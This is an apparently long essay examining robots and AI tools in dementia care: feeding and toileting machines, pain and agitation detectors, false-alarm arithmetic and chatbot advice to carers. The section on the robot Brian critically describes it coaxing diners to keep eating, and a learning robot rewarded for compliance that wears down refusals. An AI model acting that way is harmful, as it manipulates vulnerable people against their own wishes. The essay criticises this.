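Tray sensors and fork cameras cannot detect swallowing. Some people with dementia hold food in their cheeks and take another mouthful on top of it. Brian's sensor readings would still indicate good progress, because food would be leaving the plate and the spoon would be going regularly to the mouth. Brian's jokes are also a risk, because laughing with a full mouth makes it easier to inhale food.

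A feeding robot's camera can recognise potato but cannot determine whether it is hot enough to burn someone or whether the resident is allowed to eat it. A person with severe dementia may react late to a burn or be unable to explain what hurts. Residents may need soft food, thickened drinks or a diet without a particular ingredient, and at a shared table they sometimes take a neighbour's plate. The robot therefore needs to identify both the person and the meal, and a carer should check the temperature and texture before feeding starts.

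A subtler hazard is that a robot may persuade people to eat when they don't want to. *Meet Brian, the Social Robot*, in University of Toronto Magazine, describes Brian asking a diner whether she dislikes her pasta, then telling her to pick up her fork and put some pasta on it. She does, but she might have disliked the pasta or been full.

Brian's sad face makes this worse. In the care home test, seven people became distracted at least once. When Brian looked sad, four replied sympathetically and the other three turned back to the robot and the activity. The team correctly counted these responses as re-engagement. But by that measure, someone who had eaten enough and kept eating to cheer up the robot would also count as a success.

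Learning software could increase the pressure to eat. Leia's dressing coach is rewarded when people comply and stay engaged, and Robinson warns that someone may have to reject the same unwelcome behaviour several times before such a robot learns to stop. At a meal, a reward for compliance would train the robot to overcome refusals. The robot should at least not be penalised when a person who has eaten a reasonable amount declines more.

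### When someone turns her head

Suppose a woman with moderate dementia has eaten half her lunch. When the robot offers her the next bite, or suggests she take one, she turns her head to the left.

| What the turn means | What else a carer might notice | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| She has had enough or dislikes the food | Closed lips, a hand pushing the spoon away | Accept it, and offer something else or try later |
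| Something has distracted her | Eyes on the television, an empty mouth | Wait, turn the television off, then give a gentle prompt |
| She is having trouble swallowing | A full mouth, coughing, a wet-sounding voice | Stop food and prompts, and get a carer to her at once |

A system like Brian that treats a turned face as distraction would respond by prompting the person to eat again. This is right only if she is distracted. If she is refusing food, the prompt pressures her, and if she is struggling to swallow, it encourages her to add food to a mouth that is already full.

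The other signs help, but they overlap. Closed lips may mean refusal, or they may be holding in a mouthful that she cannot swallow. So the robot has to act while it is uncertain. Let p be the probability that she is having trouble swallowing, H the harm of offering more food if she is, and c the cost of pausing if she is not. Pausing is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)c, or p > c ÷ (H + c)

If the harm is 500 times as bad as a needless pause, the robot should pause whenever p is above about 0.2%. It should therefore stop offering food even if it estimates a 99% chance that she is only looking at the television.

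This argument supports pausing the meal rather than ending it. A robot that took the plate away whenever someone turned their head would leave people hungry, and many people with dementia already eat too little. A pause does little harm only if a carer is close enough to look in the person's mouth and decide what to do next. If the carer is two corridors away, the person's lunch goes cold after every false alarm, and no one is there to help in a real emergency.

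### Control and company

Supporters of feeding arms argue that the arms give people back control of their meals. This is convincing in Ko's case, because he can choose the next bite and when to take it without asking someone or keeping pace with a helper. An arm may even make meals more sociable. One user wanted it to move out of the way after each bite so that they could see the person across the table better.

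The argument is much weaker for someone who cannot operate the controls. If the software chooses the food and the moment, control passes from a carer to whoever set up the machine, and a carer is easier to refuse. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen, in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), connect dignity with being able to choose how to do a task, or whether to do it at all. At a meal, that includes the freedom to leave food uneaten. The case for a talking robot is stronger here than the case for an arm, because the person still lifts the spoon and can refuse without effort.

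The objection about company is also serious, because meals may be the longest time all day that anyone sits with a resident who needs feeding. Dietitians interviewed for *Potential and limitations of socially assistive robots to support malnutrition care* had often noticed that people eat better in company. Some thought a robot could be a companion when nobody else was available, provided that it gave real answers rather than stock phrases, though one of them assumed it could not join the person in eating.

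Robots do not always reduce human contact. At the Toronto care home, people laughed with onlookers and carers about what Brian was doing. But those sessions took place in a busy shared room with researchers present. A care home that buys a robot to save staff time is more likely to leave a resident alone with it.

For people with dementia who might choke, though, a robot saves little staff time, because somebody still has to be close enough to notice a problem and act on it. That person might as well sit at the table, talk and eat too.

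## Toileting: falls, privacy and dignity

The fair comparison for a toileting machine is the help that people with dementia get now. Two ethnographies, in which researchers spent months watching everyday life on hospital wards in England and Wales and talking to people there, found that this help is often poor. *The canary in the coal mine* (Boddington and Featherstone, 2018) drew on 154 days of observation in five hospitals. *Pad cultures* (Northcott, Boddington and Featherstone, 2022) added another 180 days on six wards, with 562 short interviews with staff, patients and visitors. The researchers took notes in the corridors and did not watch intimate care behind the curtains or in the toilets.

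### "You've got a pad on"

Staff on all six wards routinely put absorbent pads on people with dementia, including people who were continent and could walk. One care assistant said she had put a pad on a woman "just in case", and confirmed that the woman was continent. Staff then expected people to use the pads. When people asked for the toilet, staff often answered, "You've got a pad on".

The woman in bed 17 got two different responses to needing the toilet on the same day. A nurse covering for a colleague's break walked her there and stayed because the woman asked her to. When the colleague returned, she asked the nurse why she had done this, since the woman had a pad on. Later the woman stood up and said she needed the toilet, and a care assistant told her to go in the pad. The woman tried to take it off and sat on her chair. Someone shouted across the bay that the chair was not the toilet,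 and she replied that she couldn't wait.

Northcott and colleagues cite estimates that 17% to 36% of previously continent people with dementia become incontinent after a hospital stay. Illness must account for some of this, but the use of pads in hospital probably contributes. For *A taboo within a stigma?* (2011), Drennan, Cole and Iliffe interviewed 32 family carers. One had kept her husband dry at home by helping him. He came back from seven days in hospital wearing pads, and it took her weeks to get him to use the toilet again.

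Ethnographers choose scenes that are revealing, so their work cannot show how often staff refuse such requests. They also recorded better care on one ward, where the nurse in charge had the whole team spend the first hour of the morning helping up to 18 patients to the toilet. The patients were noticeably calmer afterwards, but when that nurse was off duty, staff soon went back to relying on pads.

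### Being seen, handled, rushed and ignored

"Dignity" has several meanings, and only some help us judge a bathroom. In *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) distinguish the worth every person has, however badly others treat them, from "social dignity", which depends on that treatment. Social dignity includes both self-respect and the respect others show. It can change from one trip to the toilet to the next, and the ward studies suggest four ways it can be damaged.

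Being seen is the most obvious threat to dignity. Staff were about to wheel an 88-year-old woman to the bathroom on a commode, in a hospital gown, when two junior doctors stopped in front of her and told her a scan had shown signs of a stroke. Being handled can be worse. A 77-year-old man with very little speech kept shouting "HEY" while a care assistant checked his pad. She had asked whether he minded, but then told him she had to do it.

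Staff can rush people gently. Another care assistant, friendly throughout, asked a man several times to pull up his trousers, then called a nurse so that the two of them could do it for him. Staff also often ignored people. A visitor told them that his father had faeces all over his hands, and 13 minutes later the father was still waiting while they did other jobs.

Protecting a person's safety, privacy or dignity can compromise one of the others. A curtain hid one woman from view while she sat on a commode, and the tea trolley went past without anyone offering her a drink. A machine that gives people more privacy could also cause them to be ignored.

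### Why patients get up alone

Toileting is also dangerous. About 45% of hospital falls are related to it, according to figures cited in *Towards human-centered AI and robotics to reduce hospital falls* (Rafferty, Cretaro and colleagues, 2024). The team, engineering students and their supervisor in New York State, interviewed five nurses and held a two-hour design session with ten people, mostly nursing students. They also showed seven clinicians short films of patients who needed the toilet and asked how each patient would feel. None of the 22 took part as a patient, although one nurse described her own hospital stay after surgery. She had pressed the call button, waited a long time, and finally walked to the toilet alone, still attached to her drip.

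Urgency is only one reason people get up alone. Some feel guilty about taking up a busy nurse's time, and others are too proud to admit that they need help. Some fear that calling will mean having to use a bedpan in a shared room. People with dementia may also forget the instruction to call, or may not know what the button is for. The woman in bed 17 did not seem to understand the red buzzer in the toilet when the nurse showed it to her.

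A nurse can assess a patient's risk of falling while helping them to the bathroom. One nurse said she sits the patient on the edge of the bed with their legs dangling and asks how they feel. Then she has them stand, checks that they can bear weight, and watches the first few steps. By then she can judge whether they will reach the bathroom or should turn back. A risk score from the day of admission is a poor substitute, because a new drug, an infection or a drop in blood pressure can change the risk within hours, and one nurse said that almost everyone scored as high-risk anyway.

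A trip to the toilet can take 20 to 30 minutes, so nurses leave to do something else while the patient is on the toilet. Some patients fall because they don't wait for the nurse to come back.

The design session produced 11 ideas. Five would give staff better information, such as how many people a patient needs to help them stand. The other six would help with lifting and moving, and five of those were changes to beds, walkers or toilet seats already in the room. Participants gave the highest helpfulness rating to an imaginary bladder sensor that would alert a nurse before the need became urgent. Rafferty and colleagues had started with the idea of a robot that would take patients to the bathroom in place of a nurse, but nobody designed a robot that did the whole job. The researchers ended up recommending AI that predicts toileting needs and fall risk from moment to moment, and powered parts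 built into existing furniture. Nurses have an interest in keeping their role, though, and nobody asked the patients, some of whom might have preferred a machine.

### Bladder scanners

An alternative to a bladder sensor is prompted voiding, in which a carer asks every two or three hours whether the person needs the toilet, helps them go if they say yes, and praises them for it. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about non-surgical interventions for urinary incontinence* summarises nine trials of this method with 674 people. In the two that counted wet episodes over a full day, prompting prevented about one a day, but the trials were small and poorly reported. Some carers told Drennan and colleagues in interviews that prompts led to arguments because the person felt treated like a child.

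Prompting also relies on the person saying whether they need the toilet. Someone who does not notice a full bladder may say no and be wet an hour later. A portable ultrasound scanner held against the lower abdomen can estimate the volume of urine in the bladder without relying on the person's answer.

Suzuki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2019), in *Ultrasound-assisted prompted voiding care for managing urinary incontinence in nursing homes*, tested an ultrasound bladder scanner in Japan. Staff estimated each resident's usual bladder capacity by adding the average volume passed to the average volume left in the bladder. They scanned the bladder every two or three hours and prompted the resident if it held more than 75% of that capacity. For example, someone who usually passes 200 ml and retains 50 ml has a capacity of 250 ml, so staff would prompt them above about 188 ml. Homes in the comparison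 group used ordinary prompting. The 80 residents in the analysis had a median MMSE score of 15.

| Group | Residents | Median daytime leakage before | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 35 | 150 g | 180 g |
| Prompting after a scan | 45 | 300 g | 250 g |

*From Suzuki and colleagues, who weighed the pads.*

Leakage fell by more than a quarter in 51% of residents with the scanner and 26% of the others. This is probably the best evidence for any toileting device in people this impaired, but it is not strong. The scanner group started with twice as much leakage and still leaked more at the end. The researchers measured leakage on only one day before and one day after, so some people with very bad first days would have improved anyway. Residents' quality of life did not change. Hao and Mahood, in *Bladder Scanners in Personal Care Homes*, a review for Canada's health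 technology agency, add that nobody was blinded, the trial was too small, and they found no evidence on whether scanners are worth their cost.

A later review, *The effect of conservative non-pharmacological interventions on the management of urinary incontinence* (O' Callaghan, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), covers this trial and 11 others of exercise, prompting and similar care for frail older people. The pooled reduction in leakage was not statistically significant, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence very low.

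Wearable sensors would save staff from scanning by hand. DFree, the best known, sits on the lower abdomen and takes ultrasound readings throughout the day. Strauven, Vanden Abeele and colleagues tried it on seven residents for three to five days each (*Supporting Continence Care Management in Nursing Homes*). They stopped early with two because the readings were wrong, probably because of thick fat or loose skin, both common in old age. AIC nevertheless recommends DFree to care providers in Singapore, citing the maker's figure of 30% less carer time (*wearable bladder sensor*). Hofstetter, Ritter-Herschbach and colleagues, who planned a hospital trial, considered it unclear how much the device helps nurses (*Ultrasound-Assisted Continence Care Support in an Inpatient Care Setting*, 2023).

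A correct reading can still do harm if staff trust it over the person. On one ward, a woman said she thought she needed the toilet. The nurse checked the notes and told her she had already opened her bowels that day, and the woman doubted her own feeling. A bladder scanner could have the same effect several times a day, but it can also support what a person says. In *Verification of effectiveness of using self-usable bladder volume measurement device*, Shimoyama, Ushida and colleagues (2023) scanned eight nursing home residents. One kept feeling the urge to go but could not. The scan showed urine still in the bladder, and a nurse drained it with a catheter. Two others had frequent urges with an empty bladder, and staff decided they should see a urologist. The study had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence on whether scanning reduces incontinence, but these three cases are a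 good model of how to use a reading.

### Wet pads

Wetness sensors are simpler. A strip or clip on the pad detects urine and alerts a carer, so nobody has to open the person's clothes to check. But when an experimental smart pad was tested on 18 nursing home residents with dementia, its estimate of how full it was could be off by 30% or more.

*A post-market, cluster randomized controlled trial* (Hayder-Beichel, Agholme and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial sensor, the TENA SmartCare Change Indicator, with 108 nursing home residents who could not reliably signal that they needed the toilet. Daily care time fell by 30 minutes with the sensor and by 16 minutes without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Residents with the sensor slept better, presumably because fewer people woke them to check. The manufacturer paid for the trial and employs two of the four researchers.

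A bigger worry is the trial's measure of efficiency, which added up the time staff spent on pad checks, pad changes, changes of clothes and bedding, and visits to the toilet. A lower total was better, so a home that stopped taking people to the toilet could count as more efficient. The sensor would then make the care that Northcott and colleagues criticise run more smoothly.

The same technology can help people to use the toilet. Behaviorist Book Club's *Persons with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease learn to use urine alarms* summarises a 2011 study by Lancioni and colleagues in which an alarm beeped at the first drops of urine and a carer then suggested going to the toilet. This reportedly prevented most large accidents. I Advance Senior Care's *Reducing falls by tackling incontinence* describes a home near Baltimore that used a pad sensor to chart when residents with dementia were wet,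 so that staff could take them to the toilet beforehand. All of these residents had fallen while trying to get to the toilet alone. But each project involved only three people, and the alarm works only if a carer can come at once.

### Fall detectors and lifts

Hospitals already use pressure sensors that sound an alarm when someone leaves a bed or chair, and cameras that let staff watch patients remotely. Neither gives staff much warning. One nurse told Rafferty and colleagues that staff run when the alarm rings because the patient is already getting up.

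Bathrooms are harder to monitor because an ordinary camera that can pick up a fall also films people undressed. A depth sensor measures the distance to each surface, which gives the outline of a body without a recognisable face. Radar sends out radio waves and analyses the reflections, so it needs no picture and works in the dark. Both intrude less than a camera but capture less information. They may register someone dropping heavily onto the toilet seat as a fall, or miss someone sliding slowly down a wall. As with DRESS, developers often test such detectors on healthy volunteers, who in this case fall on purpose. Even a perfect detector would only shorten the time someone spends on the floor after a fall.

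False alarms also matter more in the bathroom than in most rooms. Suppose 40 residents each use the bathroom six times a day, and two of them fall there in a 30-day month. A detector that catches both falls but gives a false alarm on 1% of the 7,200 visits will raise about 74 alarms, of which 72 are false. Each false alarm sends a carer through the door while somebody is using the toilet. If staff get used to false alarms and stop hurrying, the two residents who fall will wait longer for help.

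Hospitals have had hoists and standing aids for decades, but the clinicians complained that these are bulky, often need two members of staff and are rarely nearby. Hoists can also hurt patients, and one participant remembered a patient screaming and crying in one. Participants therefore insisted that a lifting robot must stop at once if a patient says "stop" or "ow".

That rule would not be enough for the man who shouted "HEY". He later shouted it again when a care assistant asked if he wanted to go to bed, then said yes when she repeated the question. If a robot stopped every time he shouted, it would never get him to the toilet, but if it learned to ignore his shouts, it would carry on when he was in pain. Robots are still far from being able to do this task. When AIREC lifted its mannequin, it did not have to work in a cramped bathroom, pull down anyone's trousers or keep a frightened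 person upright. Nobody knows how people with dementia would react to it.

### The case for a machine in the bathroom

Felber and colleagues argue that robots may be better than people at intimate care such as toileting. Most adults use the toilet, wash and dress alone, and many feel humiliated when someone has to help them. They argue that a person helped by a robot keeps more self-respect than one who depends on a carer, because the robot is a tool and no other person has to watch. They limit this argument to tasks that people normally do in private, and would leave meals and hairdressing mostly to humans. They also expect carers to have more time for conversation and be less exposed to sexual harassment.

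They base the argument on dignity instead of autonomy because people often assume that someone with dementia cannot make autonomous choices, and then stop asking what that person wants. But nobody can say that a person with dementia has less dignity than anyone else.

Some evidence from families supports this view. One son told Drennan and colleagues that he and his sister had had terrible rows because she would not let him look after their mother alone, in case he had to help their mother use the toilet. A machine that gave this help might have settled the argument. Toilet seats that wash and dry the user already do the most intimate part of the job, so the carer can wait outside the door. However, the jet of water could terrify someone who did not expect it.

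The argument depends on the person seeing the machine as a tool. Some of the people in Drennan and colleagues' study did not recognise a commode as a toilet, and a robot with moving arms is much stranger than a commode. Felber and colleagues accept that users will probably need some cognitive ability, and that people with dementia may feel treated like objects. Their safeguard is that the user can always start or stop the robot with a button, a phone or a spoken command, but the woman in bed 17 could not follow an explanation of one red buzzer.

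She did not want to be alone either, and asked the nurse to stay with her in the toilet and help her back. For somebody who is frightened or lost, another person's presence can protect dignity more than privacy does. Carers described using jokes and reassurance to get through the embarrassment, and nurses described persuading proud patients that it was all right to accept help. On one ward, a care assistant danced beside a man on his way back from the toilet, and they compared his quickstep with her hip hop. If a robot had efficiently escorted him instead, they would not have had that unplanned conversation.

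Defenders of robots can reply that human help is often nothing like this. One distressed carer admitted to Drennan and colleagues that he and the paid carers used considerable force to make someone sit on the toilet. Another family fastened a man's belt at the back so that he could not undo his trousers and had to use his pad. A machine that could not push that hard might be safer than an exhausted relative. This is a fair point about force, but a woman who fights off the machine because she cannot bear being touched still needs the toilet, and a person will have to come and calm her down.

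A better reply is to divide the work between the carer and a machine. A seat that rises and tilts can do the lifting while the carer talks to the person, steadies them and notices if they are weaker than the day before. Rafferty and colleagues propose something close to this, and it keeps most of the benefits that Felber and colleagues want. There is no good reason to insist on a human helper for people with mild dementia and a physical disability who understand the machine and prefer it.

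### Fewer staff

It is doubtful that carers would use the time saved to be with residents. Felber and colleagues quote the philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow, who strongly suspect that care providers will use robots to replace staff whatever the designers intend. They concede that if help with hygiene is the only human contact a person has, handing it to a robot will isolate them further.

The ward studies give some reason to expect this. On one quiet shift, with empty beds, the researchers saw staff leave people with dementia in bed in their pads and barely speak to them. Having more time did not by itself lead to more care. Pads are useful for people who leak, and staff first put them on continent patients as a precaution, but then used them as a reason not to take anyone to the toilet. Staff could come to use "the robot will take you" in the same way.

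Many places have too few carers, so without a robot a resident may wait a long time in a wet bed. That justifies using a machine that gets people to the toilet sooner, but not cutting staff afterwards. A care home that buys one should record how often each resident reaches the toilet and how many minutes they spend with another person, both before the machine arrives and six months later. If residents get to the toilet more often but spend less time with other people, the home has used the robot to replace its carers.

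## Monitoring and decision support for carers

When someone with dementia shouts, paces or hits out, they may be in pain, have an infection or be angry. If they can't explain, the carer has to guess. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites an Australian study that found pain in 65.6% of referrals to a specialist service for such behaviour. Several tools are now designed to help carers identify the cause. A wrong answer from a tool does harm only when a carer acts on it, or fails to act because of it, so we need to know how carers respond as well as how often the tool is wrong.

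### Pain scores from a face and a checklist

PainChek is an app for assessing pain in people who cannot reliably report it. The carer points a phone or tablet at the person's face for three seconds, and software looks for nine small movements linked with pain, such as tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose and parted lips. The carer then works through a checklist of 33 other signs in the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each movement or sign found adds one point. A total of 7 to 11 counts as mild pain, 12 to 15 as moderate and 16 or more as severe.

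The software supplies at most nine of the 42 points, and the rest come from the carer's observations, recorded on a standard form. Even a face with every sign of pain would therefore rate only as "mild" until the carer ticked some boxes. According to *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, nearly 15,000 nursing home staff in Australia, New Zealand and the UK used the tool for over 2.1 million assessments between 2018 and 2023, after two hours of training.

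Nobody can check these scores by asking the person, so researchers compare them with a second observer's scores or with another pain scale, which could be wrong in the same way. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. Two researchers scored patients independently, at rest and after a movement such as getting from bed to chair. Their total scores correlated well (0.71 at rest and 0.82 after movement), and the two researchers chose the same pain category 78% of the time at rest.

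That 78% is less impressive than it looks. At rest, 86% of all the scores fell into the "no pain" category, so the two researchers would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 75%. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.15 at rest but rose to 0.42 after movement. Sampson and colleagues also report a different coefficient that is better suited to data in which nearly everyone falls into one category. It was 0.76 at rest.

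More worryingly, PainChek detected pain much less often than the two older scales. At rest, PAINAD, a short observation scale, detected pain in 40% of patients, and the Abbey Pain Scale detected it in 43%. PainChek detected it in 14% of its assessments. If the older scales are right, PainChek's cut-offs miss many people in mild pain, but nobody knows which scale is right. The same researcher also completed all three scales for each patient, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

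*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared PainChek with the Abbey scale in 103 nursing home residents in the United States. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey scale, and neither knew the other's result. Agreement ranged from 69% for mild pain to 93% for no pain. The predictive value for severe pain was 38%, which the researchers attribute to the small number of severe cases. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek.

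A practical lesson for carers from the London results is to assess people for pain after they have moved. A resident sitting quietly in a chair may score zero and still have a hip that hurts badly whenever she stands. A score alone does not relieve pain, and Sampson and colleagues stress that staff also need guidance on what to do next.

### Minder: agitation and infection at home

The UK's Minder programme, led from Imperial College London, monitors people in their own homes for signs of problems. It uses infrared motion sensors, sensors on doors and kitchen appliances, and a mat under the mattress that measures breathing and heart rate. The person has nothing to wear or operate. This is an advantage because people with dementia often forget, remove or resist wearable devices, according to *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, a review of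 48 studies by Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2026).

*An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* (Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2025) used Minder data from 63 people. Each week, research staff contacted the carer or the person with dementia and noted whether there had been any agitation, such as restlessness, resistance to care or aggression, which gave 512 labelled weeks. The software compares a week's sleep, movement, light and temperature with the person's usual pattern, and estimates the probability that they were agitated at some point in the past eight days. The estimate is meant to help a clinical team decide which families to ring. Because it covers only days that have already passed, it cannot warn a carer that an outburst is about to happen.

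When tested on people whose data was not used in training, the model had a sensitivity of 71% (it identified 71% of the agitated weeks) and a specificity of 75% (it correctly identified 75% of the calm weeks). The team then sorted the results into red (probably agitated), green (probably not) and amber (unsure). Sensitivity rose to 76% and specificity to 90%, but these figures exclude the amber weeks, which were the hardest to classify.

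The size of that omission is clearer in Minder's detector for urinary infections, which people with dementia may not report. *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2024) describes the detector, which was developed with data from 117 people and relies mostly on bathroom visits, breathing at night and previous infections. When amber results were left out, its sensitivity was 75% and its specificity 88%. But when the researchers ran it every day for about two months, it rated 69% of days amber, 25% green and 6% red, so those accuracy figures apply to only about three days in ten. Monitoring 100 people would produce around six red alerts and 69 amber ones a day.

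The detector may still be useful. It performed about as well on data from two days before the urine test as on data from the day of the test, so an alert could lead to an earlier test. A urine test is also a fairly harmless response to a false alarm.

The agitation tool could prompt a riskier response, because clinicians can move sliders to see how a change in the home would alter the estimate. In one example, raising the evening bathroom temperature from about 19°C to 22°C cut the estimated probability of agitation from 81% to 48%. This shows how the model calculates, not that a warmer bathroom would have calmed anyone. Bright kitchen lights at night are another warning sign, but they may be on because an agitated person is already wandering about. Bafaloukou and colleagues accept that only a trial can establish cause and effect, but a busy clinician using the sliders may forget that.

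Minder's successor, MinderCare, is now both a service and a study, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Prevention Enhancing Dementia Care Through Innovative Home Monitoring Initiative* (2025). One team checks alerts for technical faults, and nurses then decide whether to contact the person or carer. The trial will follow 100 people and compare them with similar patients receiving usual care, according to its public record, ISRCTN's *MinderCare* (2025). It will count false alerts, alerts per person and, where it can identify them, serious missed events. These are the right measures, but the study was still recruiting in July 2026 and is due to finish in September 2027. MinderCare is not an emergency service, though families with sensors on the wall could easily assume that it is.

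### Why most alerts can be false

Agitation comes in episodes, and most hours are calm. Suppose it is present in 2% of the periods a detector checks, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is better than Minder's. In 10,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Agitated | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| **No alert** | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
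| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alerts, or 15.5%, are correct. As with the bathroom fall detector, errors in the many calm periods far outnumber the real episodes. In general, the share of alerts that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of periods with agitation, or the base rate. A home that checked 20 residents every hour would get about 56 alerts a day, 47 of them false. To make half the alerts correct without losing sensitivity, the developers would have to raise specificity to 98.2%.

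A base rate of 2% is realistic for short periods. For *Leveraging Self-Training and Variational Autoencoder for Agitation Detection in People with Dementia* (2024), researchers recorded 57,742 minutes of wristband data from people with clinically significant agitation and labelled 1,475 of those minutes (2.6%) as agitated. Some of the unlabelled minutes may also have been agitated, but the participants were chosen because they had agitation, so the rate is probably lower among people with dementia in general.

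A week is much more likely than a minute to include agitation, which is one reason Minder's model works with weeks. In its test data, 47% of weeks included agitation, but the proportion in ordinary use is probably lower. The next table shows how the alerts would change with that proportion if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| Share of periods with agitation | Correct alerts, detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity | Correct alerts, Minder's model before the traffic-light step |
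|---|---|---|
| 47% | 89% | 72% |
| 20% | 69% | 42% |
| 10% | 50% | 24% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 6% |

The 20% row may be the fairest to Minder, since the team used carers' questionnaires to set the red category at between 15% and 25% of weeks. In that row, about two-thirds of red alerts would be correct, based on the traffic-light figures.

*Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* praises a forecasting system with 98.6% accuracy, but at a base rate of 2%, a detector that never gave an alert would be 98% accurate. Bafaloukou and colleagues add that the system's developers tested it on only one person.

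A detector can be useful even if most of its alerts are wrong, depending on the response to an alert. One correct alert in six may be enough to justify a friendly phone call, but it is certainly not enough to justify giving an antipsychotic drug, which can cause pneumonia or a stroke.

### Advice from language models

A carer can also describe the problem to a chatbot and ask what to do. Researchers usually test this by having professionals rate the answers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a 2026 review, covers a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 answered 60 questions that carers had posted on Reddit. A panel gave 78% of the answers at least 4 out of 5. The answers scored lowest for completeness, and some suggested things the carer had already tried. In a separate comparison with Google Search, ChatGPT gave highly relevant answers more often, but it cited no sources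 and wrote at the level of a final-year school student, which many carers would find hard to read.

ADQueryAid is meant to fix part of this by having GPT-4 draw on material from the Alzheimer's Association. Twenty carers rated its usability at 83.8 out of 100, against 72.5 for ChatGPT-3.5, but these ratings don't show whether anyone received better care. The raters in these studies are also not always the people who need the advice. *Evaluating Large Language Models to Support Dementia Caregivers* (Oh, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with a version that had more detailed instructions. Ten of its 12 judges were health professionals and two were carers.

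A current language model probably contains more knowledge about dementia than most carers have, but it lacks information about the person they care for. Suppose a wife asks how to get her husband to accept his evening wash, and the model suggests warming the room, playing music and trying earlier in the day. This is good advice if he has resisted washing for months, but if he started yesterday, he may have an infection or a broken bone, and she should ring a doctor. *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about depression in old age, where broadly accurate information can be unsafe if it overlooks frailty, other illnesses or a long list of medicines. A good adviser would first ask the wife when the refusals started. Studies that rate single replies to typed questions do not measure whether a model does this.

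The strongest trial of automated help for carers included 274 participants in 43 countries. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* reports that a month with PDC30, an automated education programme, reduced carers' depression and sense of burden by about a third of a standard deviation compared with a waiting list, a modest but worthwhile benefit. The review also calls for properly sized trials that compare language models with usual care.

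### Ignored alarms and trusted advice

Staff who hear too many false alarms stop responding to them, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue. More than half of nurses silence or disable alarms, according to *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of hospital and other health settings. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* includes a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

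There is much less evidence from dementia care. Fatigue could be worse there than in intensive care, where a nurse has a few patients close by, because a care worker on a night shift may have to walk down two corridors only to find that a resident has turned over. Minder sends its alerts first to a monitoring team, which spares carers most of the false ones. But the team in *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia* worked only from nine to five, and agitation can happen at any hour.

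People may also trust a tool too much, following bad advice despite evidence against it or failing to act because the tool gave no warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists suggested readings for 50 mammograms and told them the suggestions came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans read correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

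The study tested radiologists, not care workers, and the researchers had made up the suggestions. Still, if specialists with years of training defer to them this easily, a care assistant with two hours' training may well do the same. The likely mistake with PainChek is withholding a painkiller from a resident who scores 5, even though the assistant who washes her every morning knows that she winces. With Minder, a family might put off calling a doctor because the system showed green all week. A simple precaution is to have carers write down their own judgement before they see the tool's. If the two differ, someone should check the person again.

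### People missing from the data

A model learns mostly from the people who supply most of its data. Suppose developers test a detector on the same number of episodes from each of 100 people, 90 from one ethnic group and ten from another. If it detects 93% of episodes in the first group and only 60% in the second, its overall sensitivity is still about 90%. Nobody would notice the difference unless the developers also reported sensitivity for each group.

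Bafaloukou and colleagues deserve credit for checking their model for bias between groups. They found none, and think this is because they compared each person with that person's own baseline. That method should help, but 52 of their 63 participants were white, four were Asian and one was Black. Data from one Black person can't show that the model works equally well for Black people. They acknowledge the lack of diversity and want to test the model on a broader group.

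Factors other than ethnicity can also make data unequal. Kadem and colleagues describe measurements in older people who walked slowly, in which step counters on the wrist agreed much less well with observed steps than counters on the ankle. A wrist device would therefore record the frailest people as less active than they are. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, which would presumably lower a PainChek score. As described earlier, COACH's camera failed on darker skin.

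Living arrangements also affect the sensor data. Minder's motion sensors cannot tell one member of a household from another, and 49 of the 63 people in the agitation study lived with a carer. One family carer interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* had the same trouble interpreting a similar system when more than one person was at home. People who live alone produce cleaner data, but they may have nobody to report whether they were agitated, so a model has fewer labelled weeks to learn from. MinderCare accepts people without a carer, which should help show how well its alerts work for them.

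### Empowered or watched: interviews in Germany

For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Clara Löbe and Niklas Petersen interviewed 12 people with dementia, ten of them in the early stage, and 15 family carers, nine of whom were caring for a relative at the time. The interviews took place in Germany in 2021 and 2022 and lasted about 42 minutes on average. They covered three technologies: a GPS bracelet, a camera that detects negative emotions and alerts a carer, and dressing aids (a smart clothes hanger and the DRESS system). Each technology came with a short comic strip.

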